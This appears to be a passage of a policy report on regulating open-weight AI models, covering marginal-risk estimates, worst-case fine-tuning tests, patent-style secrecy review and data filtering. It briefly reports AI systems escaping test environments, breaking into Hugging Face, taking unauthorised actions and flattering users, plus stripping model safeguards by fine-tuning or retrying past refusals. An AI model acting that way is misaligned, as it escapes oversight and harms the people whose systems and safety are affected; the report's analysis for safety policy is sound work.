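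A more awkward problem is that each release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose ten developers publish models in turn, each 10% more useful to an attacker than the last. Every developer can truthfully call its own marginal risk small, but the tenth model is about 2.6 times as useful to an attacker as the model that preceded all ten. One remedy is to freeze the baseline, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 does for biological and chemical weapons by comparing the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools.

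The method also doesn't specify who has to produce the evidence. A shortage of studies favours release if developers can publish until somebody demonstrates added harm, but favours withholding if a regulator can block a model until its developer proves it safe. Neither default suits every model. Demanding proof of safety for a small model that is plainly weaker than many already in circulation would waste time. But the developer of a model well ahead of every open model in biology should have to test it before release, because nobody else can.

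### Fine-tuning a model for the worst case

OpenAI ran a test of this sort before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Anyone with the weights can train away the refusals, so a normal safety test would have revealed little about the danger. OpenAI's researchers therefore did what an attacker might do, and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

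They trained the larger model, which has about 117 billion parameters, to stop refusing requests. For biology, they then trained it with web browsing on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles in a programming environment where it could run commands and see the results. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts so that the model makes more of them.

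The altered model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025, on the company's tests of dangerous capability. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" risk level in both fields. The altered gpt-oss did slightly better in biology than other open models but didn't substantially advance what was available. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to publish.

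The design has two strengths. It measures the model an attacker could make, which matters more than the model the developer plans to release. It also compares that model with both a fixed level of danger and what is already public, so the model couldn't have passed just because the public baseline had risen. OpenAI has more skill and computing power than almost any terrorist group, so its attempt was a fairly demanding test.

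It still isn't an upper limit, because other people can keep working on published weights for years, with better training methods and better software around the model. The biology tests measured answers and problem-solving, and a high score doesn't show that a novice could grow a virus in a laboratory. OpenAI also tested its own product, although outside experts reviewed the method. The result matters little now, since much stronger open models have appeared, but any developer can repeat the procedure on a new model.

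### How far open models trail closed ones

Withholding a model delays an attacker only for a limited time if an equally capable one will soon be available to download. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this delay for hacking by comparing two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models from American companies.

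One evaluation used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at every level as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The researchers also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack. They built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an intruder would need 32 steps to reach the final goal. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten tries. On average, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker closed model released seven months before it.

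AISI estimated from the two sets of tests that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten in similar internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. A long run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5, compared with an estimated $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model refused tasks only occasionally, and the researchers got past these refusals by trying again.

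AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no security staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeded there might fail against a well-defended company. But the researchers made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, and fine-tuning like OpenAI's might have raised their scores. The estimate covers only hacking, so it can't be used to judge how long a lead in biology would last.

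The past lag between closed and open models also doesn't predict how long the next one will be. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its estimate of the lag did not predict when open models would match them. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, an open model Moonshot released soon afterwards, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation but fell well behind the leading American models. One of the tests measured how far each model got towards exploiting 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code.

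The most capable models have improved again since then. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 1 December that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted flaw. Such an advance can lengthen the lag between closed and open models even while open models are becoming more dangerous. A hospital with old software should worry about what open models can do, however far ahead the closed ones are.

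### What attackers are using

Tests can't show whether criminals will use a capability. The best recent evidence comes from the NCSC, which handles serious cyber incidents in Britain. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the agency said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software built for authorised security testing, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

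The rise fits the NCSC's earlier forecast that capable open models would probably make it easier for threat groups to build such tools. But in November the NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, though they made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

Even though attackers could already do all of this, the marginal risk is not low if they now do it ten times as often. The third and fourth steps of the framework by Kapoor and colleagues require an assessor to consider both what a single attack can achieve and how many attacks the defences can absorb. A test of peak ability, such as the hardest level of AISI's tasks, will miss harm that comes from cheaper attacks.

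The NCSC's report doesn't establish how much of the rise comes from open weights. The published account doesn't count incidents or separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access to closed ones. The evidence is also very recent. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. If criminals can buy resold access to hosted models, an assessor also can't assume that keeping a model's weights private prevents harm.

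### A worked example

A rough calculation helps to show which facts would change a decision. The figures here are illustrative. Imagine a model that would help an amateur make a biological weapon, and suppose that:

- publishing its weights adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a successful attack;
- a successful attack starts a pandemic that kills 30 million people;
- another developer will publish an equivalent model in six months.

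The expected number of extra deaths is the added yearly probability of an attack, times the deaths it would cause, times the fraction of a year before the equivalent model appears. This gives 0.001 × 30,000,000 × 0.5, or 15,000. That figure is an average, because most likely nobody would die, but there is a very small chance that 30 million people would.

| Change to the example | Expected extra deaths |
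|---|---|
| None | 15,000 |
| Equivalent model in 4 months | 10,000 |
| Equivalent model in 8 months | 20,000 |
| Added probability of 0.01 points a year | 1,500 |
| Added probability of 1 point a year | 150,000 |
| Attack kills 10,000 people | 5 |
| Attack kills 100 million people | 50,000 |

The range of four to eight months is the general gap between open and closed models in AISI's trends report, which took it from outside data. Using eight months instead of four only doubles the answer. The probability and the death toll are much less certain, and plausible values for either can change the answer by a factor of a hundred or more.

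The time until an equivalent model arrives matters even less once the benefits of publication are counted, because the harm and the benefit both build up until then. Suppose that publishing the weights is worth $40 billion a year more to the public than offering the same model as a hosted service, and that society would pay $5 million to prevent one death. The benefit is then equivalent to preventing 8,000 deaths a year. If an attack would kill 30 million people, publication does more harm than good when it adds more than about 0.027 percentage points, or roughly one chance in 3,750, to the annual probability of an attack. This threshold is the same whether the equivalent model arrives in four months or eight.

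If similar models are already public, releasing another probably adds little benefit as well as little risk. Supporters of release sometimes overlook this when they argue that the added risk is small. A longer lead strengthens the case for withholding mainly if people would use the time to build lasting defences, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

None of the tests above can distinguish a probability of one in 3,750 from one in 1,000. OpenAI's method can show whether a model has enough knowledge to help, but the probability also depends on how many people want to cause a pandemic and have some chance of succeeding, which evaluators can't find out by testing models. They should therefore acknowledge that any assessment of this kind of hazard rests partly on judgement about terrorists.

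In a 2025 forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a similar estimate for open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guessed that such models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only well-guarded closed models had this ability. He stressed that the estimate was very uncertain.

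Greenblatt's stated inputs give a lower number than 100,000 deaths a year. He put the toll of Covid-19 at about 30 million, and thought open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33%, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. Greenblatt said that the worst outcomes were far worse than the typical one and that one attack might inspire others, which could account for some of the difference. Even so, a threefold gap within a single careful post shows how imprecise these estimates are.

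A commenter on the post checked the scale against past epidemics and pandemics, which killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year between 1900 and 2023. At today's population, that would be about 2.36 million people a year. Greenblatt's 100,000 would raise this by about 4%. That doesn't sound absurd, but the historical average can't confirm it because it includes no attacks by amateurs using AI.

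Greenblatt valued the expected loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large. He still thought releasing such models was probably better on balance. He put the chance that AI systems would eventually take control from humans at roughly 30%, and believed open weights would reduce it by helping safety researchers outside the big companies and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He didn't campaign for release, because the expected number of deaths was large and the benefit was uncertain. He also said the benefit would be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models, and that open release would probably become harmful once models could significantly speed up AI research.

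## Set up a review before release

Somebody has to apply the chosen standard before the weights are published, because published weights can't be recalled. The US patent office has long checked applications for dangerous inventions before publishing them, and an AI regulator could copy parts of its procedure. But the procedure relies on inventors coming to the office because they want a patent, and developers who publish weights have no such reason to go to a regulator.

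### How the patent office screens applications

USPTO staff check every patent application when it arrives, including provisional applications and international ones filed through the office. According to *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing*, a chapter of the USPTO's manual for examiners, a designated team makes the first check. Other examiners must watch for sensitive material added later, and no patent can issue until its application has cleared the security review. An AI regulator would need a similar rule for updated models, since a developer could submit a harmless version and then train it further.

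If the team finds something that might affect national security, it refers the application to the defence agencies, whose specialists decide whether to request a secrecy order. If they request one, the Commissioner for Patents issues it. The House Committee on Government Operations wrote in 1980 that the patent office "waits table for invention secrecy", because it had to issue an order on request and couldn't lift one until the agency agreed. The agency heads who were supposed to make these decisions had delegated them "far down into the military and civilian ranks". The committee asked for a representative of the Secretary of Defense at its August hearing, but none came.

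According to Locke (2019), in *The Invention Secrecy Act*, the patent office may license the inventor to file abroad, issue a secrecy order, or do nothing in the six months after filing. If it does nothing, the inventor may file abroad once the six months are up. An inventor who files abroad sooner without a licence generally loses the US patent.

If the government doesn't respond, an inventor can file abroad, but the US patent still has to wait for clearance. The patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, but withholds it if there is a secrecy order. Until an order arrives, the inventor can describe the invention in public. A review of model weights couldn't work like that, because a developer could publish the weights before the reviewers decided, and their decision would then come too late.

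The six months also include time an application spends in a queue. In June 1979 the patent office added a processing step before the security check without enough staff to do it. By January 1980 the queue had grown from 17,300 applications to about 27,000. That was 64 working days' worth, so about half of the six months passed before any defence agency saw an application. The office suspended the new step, and by the end of March the queue was down to 18,000. Inventors usually waited until the eleventh month to file abroad, so the delay mattered less to them than it would to a developer racing a competitor.

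During the Second World War the procedure favoured secrecy more strongly. Technical staff from four agencies read each referred application, and Gross found that one agency's recommendation was enough to impose a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift it. This rule makes sense if publishing the wrong invention does far more harm than withholding the wrong one. But when any one agency can block a release, the most cautious agency effectively sets the standard.

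### How many applications end in secrecy

During the war, about one in 25 patent filings received a secrecy order. Between 2005 and 2015, according to Gross, the patent office received 5.8 million applications and issued 1,171 secrecy orders, or roughly one for every 5,000 applications.

Older estimates imply a much higher rate. Sabing Lee wrote in a 1997 law review article that about 3% of applications fell into the fields on the screening list, and that 5 to 10% of the applications the military reviewed ended in secrecy. Together these figures give one secrecy order per 333 to 667 applications. At that rate, 5.8 million applications would have produced 8,700 to 17,400 orders, so the estimates don't fit the later record.

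They do fit the late 1970s. Judging by the House committee's queue figures, the office screened about 420 applications per working day, or some 105,000 a year. Defence agencies had to review more than 4,000 new applications a year, nearly 4% of the total. The office issued 243 orders in 1979, about 6% of the number reviewed and one for every 430 applications. After that, the number of orders a year fell by more than half, while applications rose about fivefold.

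| Period | New secrecy orders | Applications | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | about 11,200 | about 280,000 | 1 in 25 |
| 1979 | 243 | about 105,000 | 1 in 430 |
| 2005–2015 | 1,171 | 5.8 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 356 | about 466,000 | 1 in 1,300 |

The wartime total of applications is calculated from Gross's rate. The 2024 total comes from congressional testimony by Squires (2026), who reported 475,233 new filings in fiscal year 2025, 2% more than the year before.

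Secrecy orders have become more common again in the past few years. Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists the patent office's counts of new orders, which rose from 45 in fiscal year 2020 to 125 in 2023 and 356 in 2024. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a figure of about 50 orders a year among 600,000 applications, which is close to the counts for 2020 and 2021 but far too low for 2024.

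Very few of these orders apply to private inventors. Nestor calculates an average of 15 private-inventor orders a year over the five years to 2024, or about one for every 30,000 applications. There were none in 2024, so that year's jump came entirely from other kinds of application. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356 new orders.

The work doesn't take many people. In the lawsuit that IPWatchdog covered, Robert Stoll, a former patent commissioner, said it involves "only a few dozen" of the office's 10,000 or so employees. His statement helped the unions' case that security was a minor part of the office's work. Even if 50 people did nothing else, each would have to check about 38 applications every working day. That is possible because a trained reader can usually recognize a harmless invention, such as a new kitchen tap, within minutes.

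Nobody can tell what a model can do by looking at its weights, so reviewers would have to run tests that take days or weeks. But they would have far fewer cases than patent reviewers do. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, counts roughly five frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models. A review office for AI would therefore need a few highly skilled testers and a lot of computing power.

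### Giving developers a reason to come forward

Locke points out that only inventors who want a US patent have to disclose their inventions to the patent office. Patent screening has always had this gap, but patents are valuable enough that most commercial inventors apply anyway. Some firms that received wartime orders did stop patenting for a while. The main penalty for avoiding the review is losing the patent.

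Developers don't need to ask the government for anything when they upload weights, so officials have no request to refuse and may not learn of a model until its release. A review of open models therefore needs another way to get developers to take part.

The most direct way to set up a review is a legal duty to give notice before release. Third Way, another US think tank, proposed in August 2026 that laboratories should have to go through a review before releasing a frontier model in the United States. The proposal would define frontier models by their capability and amount of training. A legal duty applies even to developers who want nothing from the government, as long as its courts can reach them. A determined developer could still release the weights from another country.

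The effect of such a duty depends on what happens when the reviewers are slow. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a plan that would require developers to submit frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Under the plan, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". An ordinary staff shortage caused the patent office's trouble in 1979, and the same could easily happen at CAISI.

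Without a deadline, an agency could block a release by never finishing its review. A better rule might allow release after the deadline if the model had passed a short first screen, and require the agency to issue a decision with reasons if it had not.

Governments could instead offer developers something they want, which is closer to the patent bargain. Leading AI companies have said for years that antitrust law discourages them from working together on security. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at rival firms. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes a safe harbour, or protection from antitrust penalties, for companies that cooperate on safety or against the theft and copying of their models. In return, they would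 have to publish the weights of capable models at regular, announced intervals, provided that each model had first passed an independent risk evaluation.

This would let evaluators check each model before its scheduled release. But it would mainly attract companies that now keep their best models closed. A developer that already publishes its weights and has no use for antitrust protection would gain nothing by joining, and that probably includes the Chinese companies whose models the proposal is meant to displace. The proposal would lead to open releases that wouldn't otherwise happen, which could increase risk if the evaluations were weak. Evaluators might find it hard to fail a model that customers expected by a set date.

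A safe harbour from liability would reward testing more directly, because a developer whose model passed the tests would face fewer lawsuits if somebody later misused it. A small open-weight company might value this more than antitrust protection. However, the threat of lawsuits also gives developers a reason to be careful. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbour, as the backstop of the plan it examined. A narrower safe harbour could protect developers only against claims about hazards that the tests covered, and withdraw it from anyone who had concealed results.

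Government purchasing rules would be weaker but would need less new law. Public bodies could refuse to use any model that had not been reviewed, and companies that sell them hosting or support for open models would then press developers to submit their models. Simon Hedlin's plan to pay developers whose open models meet safety standards also relies on a financial incentive. But a developer that gives its weights away and has no government customers could ignore the rule.

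Hosting platforms may be the closest substitute for the patent office as a place to screen models before release, because developers who publish weights usually want people to find them. A site such as Hugging Face could ask for test results before listing a very capable model, and cloud companies could ask for them before running it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that these services make even a ban on dangerous open models enforceable. Users have to download the weights from a platform or run the model on rented servers, and the main companies that provide these services are subject to US law.

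MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that gun bans have improved public safety even though some criminals keep their guns. That comparison is weak because a file, unlike a gun, can be copied for everyone. The argument about cloud companies is stronger. Few people own machines that can run a model the size of Kimi K3, so many attackers would have to rent them.

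Checking models before they are first listed would also catch a hazardous one while few copies existed, which a later ban could not do. The checks would miss developers who used a file-sharing network or a foreign host. They would work better against companies that want customers and a good reputation than against someone who wants the model to be freely available.

### Review as it stands in December 2026

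In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the US government to monitor open models, after considering whether to restrict or promote them. The NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists possible restrictions, including a ban on wide distribution, licences for firms that receive the weights, and compulsory staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and checks for harm along the way.

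The NTIA thought restrictions might make biological weapons harder to develop, but they would also slow safety research and could push investment and talent abroad. The risks would remain if other countries didn't impose similar limits. It also warned against badly drawn thresholds. People were already making sexual images of children with models well below 10 billion parameters, the minimum in the NTIA's definition of a powerful "dual-use" model.

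Monitoring would be expensive for the government and a burden on small companies, but it would give officials time to learn how to respond. Promoting openness, for example through subsidies or purchasing rules, would be the lightest burden on developers, but it would also leave officials knowing the least about the risks. Besides monitoring, the NTIA wanted the government to set criteria for which models should be tested "before weights are made widely available".

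Two years later the government adopted a review that apparently covers only closed models. The White House finalised the voluntary programme in August 2026 but did not plan to publish it, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. The exclusion of open weights leaked. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that developers give CAISI, which runs the programme, 30 days of early access to test a model's hacking abilities. It named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft as the companies covered.

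If Forkast is right, the programme doesn't test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the threat against which defences are slowest to build. It is also unclear how voluntary the programme is. MacCarthy calls it "voluntary in name only", because a company that refused might face export controls or other retaliation.

On 6 December 2026 Axios reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government systems, also reviews unreleased models, more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally delays them. According to the article, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, which a forum user reposted (interstice, 2026), the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". Axios also reported that officials had asked the leading laboratories to pause work that might help break encryption, and that it was unclear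 whether all of them had complied.

This is a single news report that names no rejected model and gives no reasons for any rejection. It also doesn't state whether any of the models would have been open, or what would happen to a company that refused. If the report is accurate, the strictest AI review in the United States has no published rules, and nobody outside the government can work out what share of models the NSA stops. Invention secrecy is more transparent, since it has a statute and yearly counts of orders.

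Axios considered the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the most advanced models properly, which is a good reason to involve it. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it might want to keep a model that is good at hacking from the public and use it itself. Military agencies had a similar double role in patent secrecy, as users of the inventions they judged. The problem would be smaller if the NSA gave technical advice and a body without that interest made the final decision.

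The European Union has the most developed public rules. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that the model will reach it. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of what it can do.

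Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. Offering a model for download in the EU counts as putting it on the market, even if the developer is based elsewhere.

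Training triggers the European duty, so officials can learn about a model before its release even if the developer wants nothing from them. This fills much of the gap that a patent-style system would leave. But the Act doesn't make developers wait for approval. The Commission can demand changes or order a developer to withdraw a model, and from August 2026 it could impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine might deter the next release, but an order to withdraw an open model wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

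### Whether to exempt open models

Supporters of the American exemption point out that several of the worst recent incidents involved closed models. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* cites the OpenAI models that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and agents running on closed OpenAI and Anthropic models that took unauthorised actions in British security tests. The article accepts that developers need better containment and testing, but objects to a review queue for every downloadable model, which it says would make Washington "the national software-release office".

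That is a fair objection to reviewing everything, but the incidents are weak evidence for exempting open models. They happened mainly because companies were testing very capable agents, and those companies kept their weights private. MacCarthy notes that Kimi K3, an open model, also escaped from its test environment, although it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

The Examiner article also argues that a closed developer controls the model, its safeguards and its hosting, and so can be held responsible for them. This seems to support the opposite conclusion. Only a closed developer can still act on a bad test result after release, so a review before release is more useful for open models.

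Reviewers can test an open model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is a simple answer to a common argument for exempting open models, that users can strip the safeguards, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy responds instead that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out.

MacCarthy also gives an example from Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit. Yoon asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus for a global pandemic, and it answered. This shows that removing the safeguards worked. It doesn't show whether the answer was correct or more useful than a textbook, which a review should determine.

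The exemption may also create an odd incentive for a safety programme to offer, since companies could avoid a 30-day review by publishing a model's weights. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test, after an outside testing firm had misconfigured the model's internet access. In August 2026 Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the reported rules, the government's testers would have examined a closed version of 1.2 but not the open one.

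Competition with China is the best argument for leaving open models unregulated. If American developers had to wait a month while Chinese ones did not, users might switch to Chinese models, and the world would be no safer. The July letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but rejects prohibition as the response. But required testing isn't prohibition, and a month's delay would do little harm to a typical model. MacCarthy would apply the same safety rules to every model offered in the US market, including foreign ones. He thinks this would also strengthen the American position in safety talks with Beijing.

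The patent office looks at every application but refers only a few for further review, which helps avoid queues. An AI review could likewise clear a model quickly if short tests showed it was no better at dangerous tasks than a fixed baseline, whether its developer planned to publish the weights or keep them private. Only models that exceeded the baseline would need the full 30 days or more. Most open releases would pass at the first step, and small developers would rarely notice the review.

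A Chinese company that publishes a model without asking would still escape the first step. American testers could examine the model only after release. By then, the remaining choice would be whether US platforms and cloud companies should keep offering it.

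## Choose how much to withhold

A developer whose model fails a safety review may still be able to rent the model out, lend it to a few trusted laboratories, or publish a version without the hazardous capability. Patent officials can also choose how much to restrict, because secrecy orders come in different strengths and inventors can ask for exceptions.

### Three strengths of secrecy order

The mildest order, Type I, covers unclassified technical data that has a military or space use and is subject to export controls. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991) explains that the owner can disclose the invention for "legitimate business purposes", which include making and selling it in the United States, and selling it abroad with any export licence the law requires. The owner may also seek patents in 18 listed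 countries that have security agreements with the United States, according to *Secrecy Orders* (2022), a section of the USPTO's manual for examiners.

A Type II order covers information that is classified, or should be, when the owner has a security agreement with the Defense Department. The owner can share it with people who have security clearance, under the usual rules for classified papers. A Type III order is the general ban, which stops the owner from telling anyone new without written consent from the Commissioner for Patents, although it often comes with a permit that relaxes this.

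The choice between Types II and III depends on the owner, not the invention. Under guidelines from 1986, reviewers recommended Type II if the owner of a classifiable invention had a security agreement, and Type III otherwise. A defence contractor could therefore discuss an idea with cleared engineers, while a lone inventor with the same idea could not discuss it with anyone new. This is reasonable if officials mainly care whether the owner can keep a secret, but it puts the heaviest restriction on the people with the fewest government connections. Any scheme that vets the users of an AI model is likely to favour large institutions in the same way.

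Inventors can also petition for a permit to tell particular people about their invention. They must explain the purpose, and anyone who wants to file abroad must name the people who will handle the papers and vouch for their "loyalty and integrity". A company that repeatedly needs to make the same kind of disclosure can ask for a general permit. In its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the USPTO expects about 20 petitions a year to disclose an invention or modify an order, and one for a general or group permit. That is few compared with the 356 orders issued in 2024. Most owners may already have the freedom they need, or some may not think a petition is worth the trouble.

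A graded system works badly if officials don't say which part is secret. The 1991 guide criticizes Type II orders for giving a classification level, such as "confidential" or "top secret", without marking the sensitive passages, so owners had to treat the whole application as classified.

An inventor can sometimes get a secrecy order lifted by deleting the sensitive material, if the agency agrees and a skilled reader could still make and use the invention from the remaining text. Deletion doesn't help if the invention doesn't work without the secret part. A developer who wants to publish a model without its hazardous capability has the same problem when that capability can't be separated from useful ones.

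The law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) make a more general case for grading disclosure in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, which is about software that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. They argue that disclosure "is not an all-or-nothing choice", since it can vary by audience, timing and detail. These options make total secrecy much harder to justify on the grounds that owners often give, which are that applicants would game the system or rivals would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg also warn that owners can use secrecy to hide their own failings, so they shouldn't have sole control over what to disclose. By the same reasoning, a developer or regulator who withholds a model should have to explain why a milder restriction wouldn't work.

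### Keep the weights and control the use

A developer can use a model internally and release nothing. This satisfies almost none of the claims for openness, although a government could still tax the developer's profits and share the proceeds. The developer can change its mind at any time. The hazardous capability still exists inside the company, so the public has to trust the company's staff and security.

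Under structured access, people use or study the model through a service the developer controls. The developer withholds the weights, and usually the training data and methods too. People can still use the model cheaply, and outsiders can look for some of its flaws.

The main advantage is that the developer can undo a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside testers found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI could not have withdrawn and that had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

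Structured access can offer much more than a chat window. Researchers can experiment on a model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without copying its weights. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but several studies that Casper and colleagues cite used such services to bring out harmful behaviour. The host can at least monitor the fine-tuning and refuse suspicious jobs. None of this helps a country that fears losing access, because the host can still switch the service off.

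Vetted access gives selected users capabilities that the public doesn't get. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 as two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Neither group gets the weights, so Anthropic can end a customer's access or change the safeguards.

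This suits cybersecurity, but vetting may be too slow in an emergency like the break-in at Hugging Face. Following the example of general permits for secrecy orders, a developer could approve hospital and company security teams in advance, so that they wouldn't have to apply during an attack.

Vetted users could also receive the weights themselves. *Beyond the Binary* suggests letting credentialed researchers download some powerful models, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Researchers could then study the model's internal workings closely, and a public body could keep a copy that no supplier could switch off. But the developer can recall those copies only if the holders cooperate and nobody has stolen one. If 50 institutions held the weights and each had a 1% chance a year of losing control of its copy, the chance of at least one leak in a year would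 be about 40%. The 1% is invented, but the risk rises with the number of holders, so a scheme like this should start with a handful of well-guarded laboratories.

### Release in stages, or publish something else

In a staged release, the developer can adjust the safeguards or the plan before each expansion of access. It can reverse every stage except the publication of the weights. All the arguments for openness still apply, though people have to wait.

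Delaying a model's open release helps most against hacking, because software companies with vetted access could fix many flaws before criminals could download the model. It would help much less against biological threats.

A quiet trial period is weak evidence that full release will be safe, because anyone planning an attack has good reason to avoid a service that monitors its users. The developer also has to be willing to stop. OpenAI did delay gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

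A developer can also publish its training data, methods or test results without the weights. Casper and colleagues want more of this openness, partly because companies often don't report how much training data they filtered out, which makes it hard for researchers to compare safeguards. Test results are usually the safest of the three to publish. Cofone and Strandburg similarly argue that publishing the error rates of decision-making software can reveal a problem without helping anyone game the software.

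Methods are closer to a patent than weights are, because using a method takes money and skill. Data can be riskier, because a collection of the most dangerous documents in a training set would help someone trying to restore a missing capability. Publishing methods or data helps outsiders check the developer's claims, but it is as irreversible as publishing weights and doesn't give a hospital or start-up a model to run.

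### Filter the training data

The most attractive compromise is to publish weights that never had the hazardous capability, but it is hard to make sure that nobody can add it later.

Developers used to try removing knowledge after training, a process called unlearning. This tends to suppress the knowledge without erasing it, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer will usually restore it. Researchers have therefore turned to the training data, hoping to keep models from ever learning the knowledge.

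The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University. It used biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the main training documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then classified the rest. Together, the two stages of filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

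They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the blocklist flagged, which must have included a lot of ordinary biology.

The filtered models' ignorance was hard to measure because always picking the longest of the four options would score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second test that didn't show the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

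They then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of this training, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training. Filtering also survived harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid one of those methods. Ordinary customers often fine-tune models, so they could remove a fragile safeguard by accident.

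Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful text, helped prevent this. But an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages defeated every defence they tested.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can find the right passage could simply read it. That is fair for their test, whose questions were meant to be easy for a non-expert who had the passage. It is less reassuring for a stronger model that could explain a difficult paper or combine several.

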